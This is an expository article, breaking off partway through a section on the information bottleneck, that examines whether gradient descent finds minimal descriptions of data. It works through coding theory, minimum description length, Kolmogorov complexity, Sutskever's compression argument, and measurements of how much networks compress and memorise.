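# Training as compression: whether gradient descent finds minimal descriptions of data

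## What does it mean to say that training is compression?

The idea that a neural network compresses the data it learns from comes from information theory, the mathematical study of messages and their lengths. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, the first stage of its development, the model processes an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. After each batch, a procedure called gradient descent changes the weights slightly in a direction that makes the actual next tokens more probable. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each change from a random sample of the data.

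Claude Shannon's 1948 work ties the probability of a message to the number of bits needed to send it, so a system that improves its predictions also becomes a better compressor, even though the training procedure contains no instruction to compress anything. Many researchers use this link to explain why language models work at all. Some go further and hold that training arrives at the shortest possible description of the text, that the shortest description of human text has to include a description of the humans, and that trained models therefore contain a working model of people, with their beliefs and intentions. Parts of this reasoning are theorems, while others rest on analogy.

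### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same predictive model, and the sender wants to transmit a text. They can agree to use short messages for likely continuations and long messages for unlikely ones. The best such scheme uses log₂(1/p) bits for a continuation with probability p. A continuation with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten, and a nearly certain one takes almost none. The total for the whole text is its code length, the number of bits needed to send it to someone who shares the model.

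Language models train on the same quantity. After each token the training program computes the logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came, and the average of these numbers is the cross-entropy loss. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, put it, current training protocols "use a maximum-compression objective". The expected loss splits into two parts:

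cross-entropy = H(D) + KL(D‖M)

Here H(D) is the entropy of the data source D, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. KL(D‖M) is the extra code length from using the model M instead of the true probabilities, and it is the only term that training can reduce.

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses the probabilities to turn a sequence of symbols into a message. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurred, divides that slice in the same way for the following symbol, and so on to the end. The message is a binary fraction that identifies the final slice. If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time comes up heads, heads, tails, the first heads leaves the slice from 0 to 0.9, the second cuts it to 0 to 0.81, and tails takes the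 top tenth, from 0.729 to 0.81. The binary digits 11000 stand for the numbers from 0.75 up to 0.78125, all of which lie inside the final slice. A receiver with the same probabilities repeats the divisions and recovers the three flips.

The final slice has a width of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and log₂(1/0.081) is about 3.6, so the five-digit message is 1.4 bits longer than the ideal. It is also longer than the three bits needed to record the flips directly. But the overhead never exceeds two bits, however long the sequence, so it hardly matters over a thousand flips.

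The link between prediction and compression is slightly weaker than the perfect equivalence researchers often describe. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that a predictor whose expected loss is δ bits above the minimum yields a compressor at most δ + 2 bits above the minimum. This compressor preserves order, meaning that texts earlier in alphabetical order receive earlier codewords. Conversely, an order-preserving compressor within δ bits of the minimum yields a predictor within δ bits. A compressor that doesn't preserve order may not yield a good predictor. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, on which much of cryptography depends), then some data sources have an efficient compressor that reaches the theoretical minimum exactly, but every efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss on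 them that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

When computing time is limited, a good compressor may not yield a good predictor. If a document opens with a long scrambled string and ends with the short key from which a known program produced it, a compressor that sees the whole document can send just the key, but a predictor reads the string first and has no feasible way to work out where it came from. This does not affect the reasoning about language models, which start as predictors and need only the result that a good predictor yields a good compressor.

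### Counting the model as well

Code length, as defined so far, is the number of bits needed by a receiver who already has the model. A receiver without the model would need the weights too. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, a study by Huang and colleagues (2024) of how compression tracks benchmark scores, acknowledges that strictly the bits for the parameters count as well. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark that ranks language models by their code length on text, likewise leaves them out. Leaving out the parameters is harmless for ranking predictors, but any claim about the shortest description of a data set must count them, because a network with enough weights could store its training text word for word and then encode it in almost no bits.

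Statisticians met this problem long before language models. Through any n points on a graph (with distinct horizontal positions) one can draw a polynomial of degree n − 1 that hits all of them, and such a curve usually predicts new points very badly. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, charges for the curve. In the simplest version, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains at length, the sender uses a two-part code: a message that first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with its help. The total is

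L(H) + L(D|H)

and the principle tells us to choose the hypothesis that makes this sum shortest. A wiggly polynomial makes L(D|H) small and L(H) large. A straight line does the reverse, and the best choice usually lies somewhere between.

Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads and 100 tails. Recording each flip as one bit takes 1,000 bits. A receiver who knows that the coin lands heads 90% of the time needs only log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.152 bits for each head, but log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits for each tail. The heads take about 137 bits and the tails about 332, for a total of 469.

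But the receiver must first learn the bias. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) works through the naive method, in which the sender names one of the 1,001 possible fractions from 0/1000 to 1000/1000. This takes log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits. That is more precision than the data can support, because a thousand flips determine the bias only to within a percentage point or so. Choosing among roughly √1000 ≈ 32 values is enough, and takes 5 bits. The coarser setting lengthens the encoding of the flips by at most about two bits. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives the general rule that describing k parameters fitted to N observations takes (k/2) log₂ N bits, to leading order. With one parameter and 1,000 flips, this is again about 5 bits. The rule covers well-behaved statistical families with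 a fixed number of parameters, so one can't calculate the description length of a neural network simply by setting k to several billion.

The same record has other short descriptions. In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and Li describe a string of coin tosses by giving the number of heads and then the string's position in a list of all strings with that many heads. For 900 heads in 1,000 flips, the count takes about 10 bits and the position about 464, or about 474 in total.

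| How the sender describes the 1,000 flips | Bits for the model | Bits for the flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per flip | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bias to the nearest thousandth, then the flips | 10 | 469 | 479 |
| Bias as precisely as the data warrant, then the flips | about 5 | about 469 | about 474 |
| Number of heads, then position in the list | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| Prequential code | none sent separately | 474 | 474 |

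The prequential code in the last row suits neural networks best. It lets the sender transmit the data without ever transmitting the model. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on an untrained model and a training procedure. The sender encodes the first item with the untrained model's predictions, both parties train on that item, the sender encodes the second item with the updated predictions, and so on to the end of the data. Because both run the same procedure on the same items, their models stay identical. Blier and Ollivier brought the method to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), retraining only at chosen intervals because a full retraining after each item would be far too slow.

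For the coin, the two parties can predict heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). The first flip takes a full bit to encode, because the formula starts at one half. If it lands heads, heads on the second flip takes log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, and the number of bits for each heads soon falls towards 0.152. Encoding 900 heads and 100 tails takes 474.4 bits in total, whatever their order. That is 5.4 bits more than the 469 needed if both parties had known the bias from the start.

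*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the regret of the code and treats it as the counterpart of L(H), the length of the model's description in the two-part code. If the loss falls to a steady level during training, the regret appears on a graph as the area between the loss curve and that level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that this area is an estimate of the information in the finished model. The estimate also rises when learning is slow, so it is large for a network that takes a long time to find a simple rule, even if the rule would fit on one line.

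The description length of a neural network therefore depends on the code used. Delétang and colleagues use a two-part code, which adds the size of the weights to the length of the encoded data. A prequential code adds only the size of the training script. For a large network, the difference can be huge. The two-part length also depends on how the weights are encoded. Grünwald treats this as the main weakness of the simple version of MDL, because the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another. Anyone who claims that training finds the shortest description should say which code they mean.

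### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity appears to settle which code to use. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald illustrates it with sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with extremely high probability no program for it is much shorter than the sequence itself. A sequence with about four times as many 0s as 1s has a complexity between these two. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print any number of them.

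The choice of programming language affects K(x) by no more than a constant that does not depend on x, since a program in one language can carry along an interpreter for another. This is the invariance theorem. A similar trick shows why nothing beats Kolmogorov complexity by much. For any computable compressor C,

K(x) ≤ |C(x)| + K(C) + a constant

where |C(x)| is the length of the compressed file and K(C) the length of the shortest program for the compressor. To print x, one can always bundle the compressor's own decoding program with the compressed file. The theorem has two limits. The constant can swamp everything else when the data are few, and no algorithm can compute K(x) in general.

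The shortest program can also be far shorter than anything a practical predictor achieves. Suppose a computer had produced a million flips of the 90% coin with a pseudo-random number generator and a short seed. A program containing the generator and the seed might print all million flips using only a few thousand bits, while a predictor that uses only the bias would still need 469,000 bits. Ordinary improvements in prediction would never close that gap, because closing it requires finding the seed.

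Ray Solomonoff turned the idea into a method of prediction in 1964. Solomonoff induction takes every predictor that can be written as a program, gives a predictor of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and predicts with the weighted mixture. Shorter programs start with more weight, and programs that predict badly lose influence as data come in. The mixture's code length for any sequence exceeds that of any given program q by at most ℓ(q) bits, however long the sequence is. This strong guarantee makes the method appealing as an ideal of learning, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that researchers now regularly cite the method as a possible part of the explanation of deep learning. He is sceptical, and argues that the attempt to define a predictor that is both universal and computable fails.

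### The compression argument

With these terms the argument takes four steps.

1. Predicting well is compressing well. A model with a lower loss gives its data a shorter code length.
2. Gradient descent ends at the shortest total description of its data, with the weights included in the total.
3. The shortest description of human text contains a model of the people who wrote it, with their beliefs, aims and habits.
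4. Trained language models therefore represent agents and their intentions.

A source model is a model of the process that produced the data, rather than a record of the data's surface patterns. Step 3 is the claim that the shortest description of human writing is a source model of human writers.

Shannon's theory and arithmetic coding establish step 1, but step 2 does not follow from it. The cross-entropy loss measures L(D|H), the length of the data when encoded using the model, and has no term for L(H), the length of the model's own description. If training favours models with short descriptions, that bias must come from the way weights translate into behaviour, from routine additions to training such as weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights), or from the path that gradient descent takes. Adding up the losses over a single pass through the data does give a prequential code length,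 which includes the extra bits needed while the model is still learning. But this sum is the length of one particular code, and a shorter one may well exist.

Step 3 concerns an ideal object that nobody has ever seen, so it could be true even if step 2 were false. Step 4 depends on both steps 2 and 3, and on the seldom stated premise that a model close in length to the shortest description also resembles it internally. Two descriptions can be almost the same length and have little else in common. Many writers hold a weaker version of the argument, in which training only tends towards shorter descriptions, and that version relies more heavily on this premise.

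Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, has done much to spread the view that training is compression. In a lecture at MIT, he started from the claim that the shortest program that accounts for the data generalises best. He said that searching for this program is infeasible, because a small edit to a program can change its behaviour completely. One can instead search for a small circuit by adjusting a neural network's weights little by little until it fits the data, and a deep network can carry out a fair amount of computation in its layers. On this account, neural networks are a workable replacement for short programs.

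Ilya Sutskever gave the fullest statement of the idea that training is compression in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, *An Observation on Generalization*. He wanted to explain why training on unlabelled data helps with tasks that the training never mentions. If a very good compressor handles two data sets, X and Y, together, it can use patterns in X to shorten its description of Y, and the number of bits it saves measures the structure they share. If X is the text of the internet and Y is some task of interest, this saving gives a mathematical reason to expect pretraining to help. The perfect compressor would use Kolmogorov complexity and extract everything in X that bears on Y, so nobody could do much better.

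Sutskever then applied this ideal to real networks. He argued that neural networks are circuits and circuits are computers, so SGD is a search over small programs, and that larger networks come closer to the perfect compressor. This is step 2 in outline, though he offered it as a way of thinking and gave no proof. He also granted that the perfect compressor is uncomputable, and that the total description length includes the parameters as well as the data. When the audience asked about the limits of the analogy, he said it was "very clearly not universally applicable" and named the search procedure as the biggest gap. The ideal compressor searches all programs afresh, whereas SGD moves by small increments and its result depends on the order of the data.

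Sutskever's evidence came from iGPT, a network OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict the next pixel of a picture, without any labels. The better the network predicted pixels, the better a simple classifier could recognise objects from its internal activity. iGPT reached about 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports that Sutskever took this as support for the compression view. The results support the claim that better prediction brings useful internal structure, but nobody measured whether the network was close to the shortest description of its pictures.

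Steps 3 and 4 come from a March 2023 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a system that imitates people could ever surpass them. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He said that to compress the statistics of human writing, one has to understand what produces them, namely people with thoughts, feelings and ideas. He concluded that all of this "could be deduced from next-token prediction". He did not discuss whether a simpler description of the same statistics might do nearly as well.

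Researchers at the leading laboratories discuss a more cautious relative of step 2, called the program-synthesis hypothesis. It holds that deep learning succeeds because it performs a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. "Program" here means a solution composed of small pieces, each of which acts on only a few inputs. Such a solution can be encoded in continuous weights and look nothing like code. Deep learning is meant to resemble Solomonoff induction in what it finds, since the two search in almost entirely different ways. Proponents rely largely on studies of the inner workings of trained networks. In image classifiers, researchers found car detectors that combine detectors for wheels and windows, and in a small network trained on modular addition, they found an algorithm that uses trigonometry.

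The same proponents acknowledge that the cases prove only that networks can learn compositional algorithms, not that they usually do or that training consistently favors simple solutions. They also acknowledge that no one has yet explained why gradient descent should find such solutions efficiently, or satisfactorily defined the program that a set of continuous weights contains. The hypothesis by itself has no bearing on steps 3 and 4, since a network could contain many compositional algorithms without any of them being about people.

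Theorists disagree about whether the Solomonoff ideal is the right thing to compare networks with. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that we cannot explain why networks generalise without something like it. Universal approximation theorems, which show that networks can approximate arbitrary functions, explain little, because histograms can do the same. An explanation has to show why a network learns a good function rather than one of the many others that fit the data. The paper leaves open how far successful architectures have a nearly universal bias before they see any data, and proposes that researchers investigate this.

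*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position, based on where a system's assumptions come from. A language model minimises its loss on a particular collection of text, which engineers have filtered, weighted and ordered. That objective alone determines neither the architecture nor the choice of data, and more computing power only solves the same statistical problem more accurately. The process never involves a mixture over programs. Some researchers have trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction, but they used data from randomly generated programs, so the algorithmic structure was already in the data. The argument allows that a network can contain algorithms, but denies that the training objective is enough to explain them.

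### The argument as a set of theorems

*Source-Modeling as Compression*, a November 2025 preprint, goes furthest. It presents the whole argument as three theorems and an assumption, all under stated conditions, and concludes that large language models come to model "the generative process underlying those outputs (human experience)".

Theorem 1, Compactness, corresponds to step 3. It requires that some program could in principle reproduce the source of the data, that the data cover the source well, and that the source does not change over time. As the data grow, the models with the shortest two-part code converge on models that match the source's probabilities, and their length approaches that of the shortest description of the source. The proof compares two models that both match the source. Both encode the data in about the same number of bits, so the shorter model gives the shorter two-part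 code.

The preprint applies this idea to people through a thought experiment. The most compact model of everything a man named Bob ever said would be a model of Bob. The most compact model of all human intellectual work would have to capture patterns of reasoning that hold across individuals. If the data also included poetry, music and personal stories, the model would have to capture how inner states lead to expression, and if it included descriptions of physical life, how a body shapes motives and thought.

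Theorem 2, Transformer Compactness, corresponds to step 2. (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.) The theorem supposes a prior P, a probability distribution over weights that is fixed before training. One can read such a prior as a code, in which a particular setting w of the weights costs log₂(1/P(w)) bits. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, large weights are expensive, and weight decay pushes against the same thing. According to the theorem, SGD with enough random noise does not stop at a single point but settles into a spread of weights with probabilities

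Q(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(−β L̂(w))

where L̂ is the loss on the training data and β sets how strongly the loss counts against the prior. This distribution minimises L̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β, a quantity from a branch of learning theory known as PAC-Bayes. Its first term is the average loss, and its second grows as the trained weights move away from the prior. The preprint equates the two terms with the two parts of the code, L(D|M) and L(M), for data D and a model M, and infers that training selects compact models. It adds that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs different parts of its input, has a limited budget, and that the network's layers have a limited width. Both, on this account, make memorisation harder.

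Theorem 2 requires weight decay above zero, small batches (which supply the noise), dropout or early stopping, a prior that makes sense as a code, and varied data whose labels are not random. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and early stopping ends training before the network fits the data too closely. Where these conditions fail, networks may simply memorise the data, according to the preprint.

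Assumption A, Capacity Sufficiency, is that current models, with 10¹¹ to 10¹² weights, are large enough to model the structure of human experience adequately. Theorem 3, the Model Effect, corresponds to step 4 and combines this assumption with the claims that training selects the most compact description and that the most compact description of human output is a model of human experience. The conclusion is that the pressure towards short descriptions leads today's models to work under the same functional constraints that shape human experience, such as reasoning, theory of mind (tracking what others believe) and choice guided by values. The preprint makes no claim about consciousness or moral status.

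It also lists predictions that could test the chain. The human-like patterns should get stronger as models get larger, possibly with a sharp threshold. Different architectures trained under matching conditions should show them to a similar degree. Removing weight decay and dropout should weaken them, and networks whose weights can be encoded more briefly should show them more strongly. A large model trained only on machine-generated logs or shuffled text should show few or none of them.

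## Do trained networks compress their data once the weights are counted?

A large network could store its training data in its weights, so a low training loss alone doesn't show that it has compressed the data. A fair test also counts the bits needed to encode the weights. Researchers have run versions of this test on image classifiers and language models, and the results depend on how they encode the weights and how much data the weights are used to compress.

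### Codes for image labels

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier ran the test on two standard sets of small labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 photographs in ten categories. The sender and receiver both have the images, so the sender transmits only the labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, or about 199,000 bits in total for MNIST and 166,000 for CIFAR-10. A network compresses the labels only if its own description plus the encoded labels takes fewer bits than that.

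| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | Accuracy on new digits | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, after shrinking the network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

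The two-part figures are minimums because they count only the weights. Even so, writing out the weights of the CIFAR-10 network takes about 2,500 times as many bits as sending the labels with no model. Removing some weights and rounding the rest, as engineers do to fit networks on phones, shortens the description a great deal, but it is still far longer than the labels. Training within a random low-dimensional subspace of the weight space brings the weights below the length of the labels, to about 9,300 bits for MNIST and 92,800 for CIFAR-10, but accuracy falls to 90% and 70%.

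The variational code, which Hinton and Van Camp brought to neural networks in 1993, describes each weight only as precisely as it needs to be. The two parties agree on a prior α over the weights. Training then produces a whole distribution β over weights instead of a single setting, and the total cost is

KL(β‖α) + the average code length of the labels under weights drawn from β

A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions adds little to the first term. Although gradient descent can minimise this sum directly, the prequential code was still shorter, at about a fifth of the length on MNIST and half the length on CIFAR-10. The prequential code used networks trained in the ordinary way, and it does not encode the weights.

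Blier and Ollivier did not settle why the variational code was longer than the prequential one. The optimisation may have stopped short of the best β. The distributions they allowed, bell curves in which each weight varies independently, may be a poor fit for the range of weights that suit the data. The exact Bayesian code, which the variational code approximates from above, may also be longer than the prequential one. They doubted that the prior was the cause, since priors of different widths gave similar results. The gap was unexpected because the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the same length for well-behaved statistical models. Deep networks, however, do not meet the conditions of that result.

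The prequential totals are about 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. They would be lower if large networks did not predict so badly at the start. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted better than plain guessing after about 1,000 photographs, but its running total did not fall below that of guessing until 5,000. Letting the two parties switch between models along the way reduces the extra code length from these early predictions. The same architecture also gave a shorter code when it was trained with altered copies of the pictures and a technique that stabilises training.

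Random labels are a useful control because networks can fit them perfectly, yet no code can shorten them much, just as no code can shorten a record of fair coin tosses much. For a random sequence of labels of any length, the chance of saving more than 11 bits is below one in a thousand. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on randomly labelled digits with the variational objective, the total description length settled at the length of the labels encoded without a model, and the weights carried no information. With the true labels, the total fell below that length, and the weights accounted for about half of the total.

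Image classifiers do compress their labels, under a code that never sends the weights. This supports the weak form of step 2, that training tends towards descriptions much shorter than the raw data, but gives less support to the strong form. The training method designed to shorten the combined description of weights and labels produced a longer one than ordinary training did, and nobody knows how far either was from the minimum. The codes also cover only the labels, which are a small part of the data.

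### Language models as file compressors

Text has no separate labels, so a language model has to encode all the data. Delétang and colleagues combined language models with arithmetic coding to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale picture fragments and recorded English speech. They split the data into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each one independently. Two of the models, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 2, had trained mostly on text. For comparison, the team trained small transformers on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. The last column includes the weights in the compressed size, at two bytes each.

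| Compressor | Wikipedia | Pictures | Speech | Wikipedia, weights included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
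| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

If the weights are not counted, Chinchilla compresses all three kinds of data better than every conventional program, including those designed for images and sound. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for pictures and 16.4% for speech, which do not match its table.) Although Chinchilla was trained on text, it does well on pictures and sound, which Delétang and colleagues attribute to in-context learning, a large language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. The small transformer lacks this ability and more than doubles the size of the pictures.

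Chinchilla turns one gigabyte of data into 140 gigabytes once its weights are counted. Compressing the weights with ordinary programs hardly helps. gzip and LZMA2 reduced the weights of a 38-million-weight transformer only to 92% and 89% of their original size. But a small transformer with 6.4 megabytes of weights compresses Wikipedia better than conventional programs can. Its weights and the encoded text together form a complete two-part code that takes up 17.7% of the original size, compared with 23.0% for the best conventional program.

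For each amount of data there is a best network size, beyond which extra weights take up more space than they save. In the table, Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points over LZMA2 on Wikipedia, so it would have to compress roughly 950 gigabytes of similar text to offset its 140 gigabytes of weights. To match the small transformer, it would need about 1,600 gigabytes. Models of this size train on amounts of text of that order or larger, so it is odd to count their weights against a one-gigabyte file.

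### Setting the weights against the training text

A simple sum shows what happens when the charge falls on the training text instead. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a recent model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose that each weight takes 16 bits and that the trained model encodes each token in 2.5 bits on average:

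weights: 8 × 10⁹ × 16 = 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits

text: 1.5 × 10¹³ × 2.5 = 3.75 × 10¹³ bits

The weights make up about 0.3% of the total, or less than a hundredth of a bit per token of training text. Without a model, encoding each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take 15.6 bits, or 2.3 × 10¹⁴ bits for the whole text. The network and the encoded text together need about a sixth of that. The figure of 2.5 bits is an assumption, but for a model trained on this much text, any realistic value would make the saving in step 1 much larger than the size of the weights.

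The same sum is a problem for the strong form of step 2. Halving the description length of the weights would shorten the total by less than 0.2%, as much as reducing the loss from 2.5 to 2.496 bits per token. Two networks could therefore have almost equal total code lengths even if one took twice as many bits to describe. A total close to the minimum is very weak evidence that the model itself is close to the shortest one available.

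With this much data, the shortest total description may not contain a small model. Ten times as many weights would add about 0.08 bits per token, so they would shorten the total description if they lowered the loss by more than that. The same reasoning applies to the parts of a network. A component that takes a million bits to describe, or about 60,000 weights, offsets its own length if it saves one bit on one token in every 15 million. The minimum description length principle would therefore favor a network that includes a great many special cases and rare facts. Such a network could contain a detailed model of human writers, but it could also contain an enormous collection of local rules.

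The weights make up a larger share of the total when there is less training text per weight. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) consider models with about 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The model in the sum above has nearly 1,900. At 20 tokens per weight, 16-bit weights add 0.8 bits per token to a typical loss of about 2.9 bits. They make up more than a fifth of the total, so a more compact description of them would matter. But Finzi and colleagues also find that the information a network takes in from its data grows more slowly than its number of weights, so counting 16 bits for every weight overstates that information most for large networks.

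Morris and colleagues measured how much information a weight can hold by training transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token and 704 per string. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so if a trained network can encode them in fewer bits, it must have stored the difference in its weights. The networks had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubled the size of the file but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

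Other methods give figures of the same order. In Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024), networks trained 1,000 times on each invented fact stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits per weight as the range such studies support.

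If the figure of 3.6 bits per weight holds for much larger networks, 8 billion weights can store about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits. That is less than a thousandth of the compressed size of the text in the calculation above. Such a network cannot be a lookup table for its training data, which would be the most obvious way to get a low loss without learning anything general. Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text are consistent with this. The networks memorized small datasets almost completely, and they began to improve on new text only when the data exceeded their capacity, perhaps because they then had to reuse the same weights for many passages.

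Limited space therefore pushes networks towards patterns that many passages share, but not towards the shortest description of those patterns, because the size of the weight file is fixed before training and using all of it does not raise the loss.

### Measuring the model through its training run

Counting bits per weight is a crude way to measure a network's description length, since many settings of the weights can produce the same predictions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that, when a network can match the data source exactly, there is a two-part code whose excess length depends on a quantity called the learning coefficient. The code gives short descriptions to predictions that a large share of the possible weight settings produce, so the number of weights alone does not determine the length.

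The regret of the prequential code, its extra length compared with the finished network's code for the same labels, offers another route and requires only a record of the training run. Blier and Ollivier had suggested informally that these extra bits contain the description of the network. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues turn the suggestion into a theorem. Write R for the regret, θ for the final weights and X for the training pictures. If training involves no randomness, then on average

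R ≥ H(θ | X)

The entropy H(θ | X) is the average number of bits needed to identify the final weights for someone who knows the pictures and the training procedure but not the labels. The corresponding code gives short descriptions to weights that the procedure often produces. If a procedure returned the same weights whatever the labels were, identifying them would take zero bits, even if they filled a hard disk and had no pattern. The theorem therefore bounds a description length relative to one training procedure, not the length of the shortest program that would produce the weights or the network's behaviour.

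The theorem also requires the network to give the training labels at least a certain probability. That minimum is the probability of the actual labels, given the final weights, among all the sets of labels that would have led training to those weights. Nobody can check this condition directly for a deep network. It fails when the network fits its data poorly, or when it memorises so thoroughly that its weights reveal the labels.

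Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on the harder CIFAR-100, with varying depth, batch size, weight decay and dropout. They compared the regret with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights correlated with the gap at only 0.25 and 0.08. Correlations were similarly strong on CIFAR-100, apart from three networks that had barely learned and had negative regret. The team has not yet tried the method on transformers or language.

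The definition of regret makes these correlations less surprising. Each term in a prequential code length is the loss on pictures the network has not yet trained on, and the regret subtracts the final loss on the training set. The regret is therefore close to a generalisation gap summed over training, so we would expect it to track the gap at the end. The experiment shows that the regret is a useful measurement that needs no separate test set, but it gives weaker evidence that networks generalise because their descriptions are short.

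Regret has another drawback as a measure of what a network has learned, because it counts memorised accidents along with general patterns. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that leaves the accidents out. For n training examples,

excess description length = prequential code length − n × (loss of the final network on new data)

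Suppose a network memorises 1,000 random labels with ten options each, and still assigns equal probability to all ten options for any label it has not seen. The prequential code for the training labels takes 3,322 bits. The final network encodes them in almost no bits, so the regret is also about 3,322 bits. Memorising these labels doesn't help the network predict new ones, which still take 3.32 bits each, so the excess description length is zero.

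Donoway and colleagues designed the measure for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished language model to a task. They want to distinguish training that draws out an ability the model already had from training that teaches a new one, which should take in more information. Like the regret, the excess description length depends on the training procedure, so a different learning rate can change it even if the data and starting weights stay the same. The team stresses that it measures gains in prediction, not what the network represents internally.

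A related measure shows why a good model for a learner with limited computing power may look nothing like the shortest program. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider only models that run within a fixed computing limit and choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. They call the information in that model epiplexity and treat the remaining bits as random to this learner. The regret, measured as an area under the loss curve, also gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

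Their example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the game and the training algorithm fit into a short program, so the finished network contains almost no information by Kolmogorov's measure. Yet the network is large and plays better than any person. A player with limited computing power benefits from a long list of learned patterns, even though one with unlimited power would need only the rules. If this is right, better training under realistic computing limits could make a model's description longer and move it further from the shortest program.

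### Compression inside the network

Researchers also use "compression" in a different sense, to mean the loss of detail as information passes through a network. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, compares this to JPEG, which saves space by dropping subtle variations in colour that people rarely notice. JPEG is lossy because the dropped detail can't be recovered, unlike in arithmetic coding, which is lossless and lets the receiver recover every bit. On this view, a language model keeps the features of a text that help to predict what comes next and discards the others.

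The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, makes the idea precise. Let X be the input, Y the thing to predict, and Z the network's internal activity in response to X. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. An ideal representation minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much a bit about the target is worth compared with a bit about the input. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks do this in two phases. First the layers gain information about the target. Then, once the training error has levelled off, they shed irrelevant information about the input, and this shedding is what makes them generalise. Two years later Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks.

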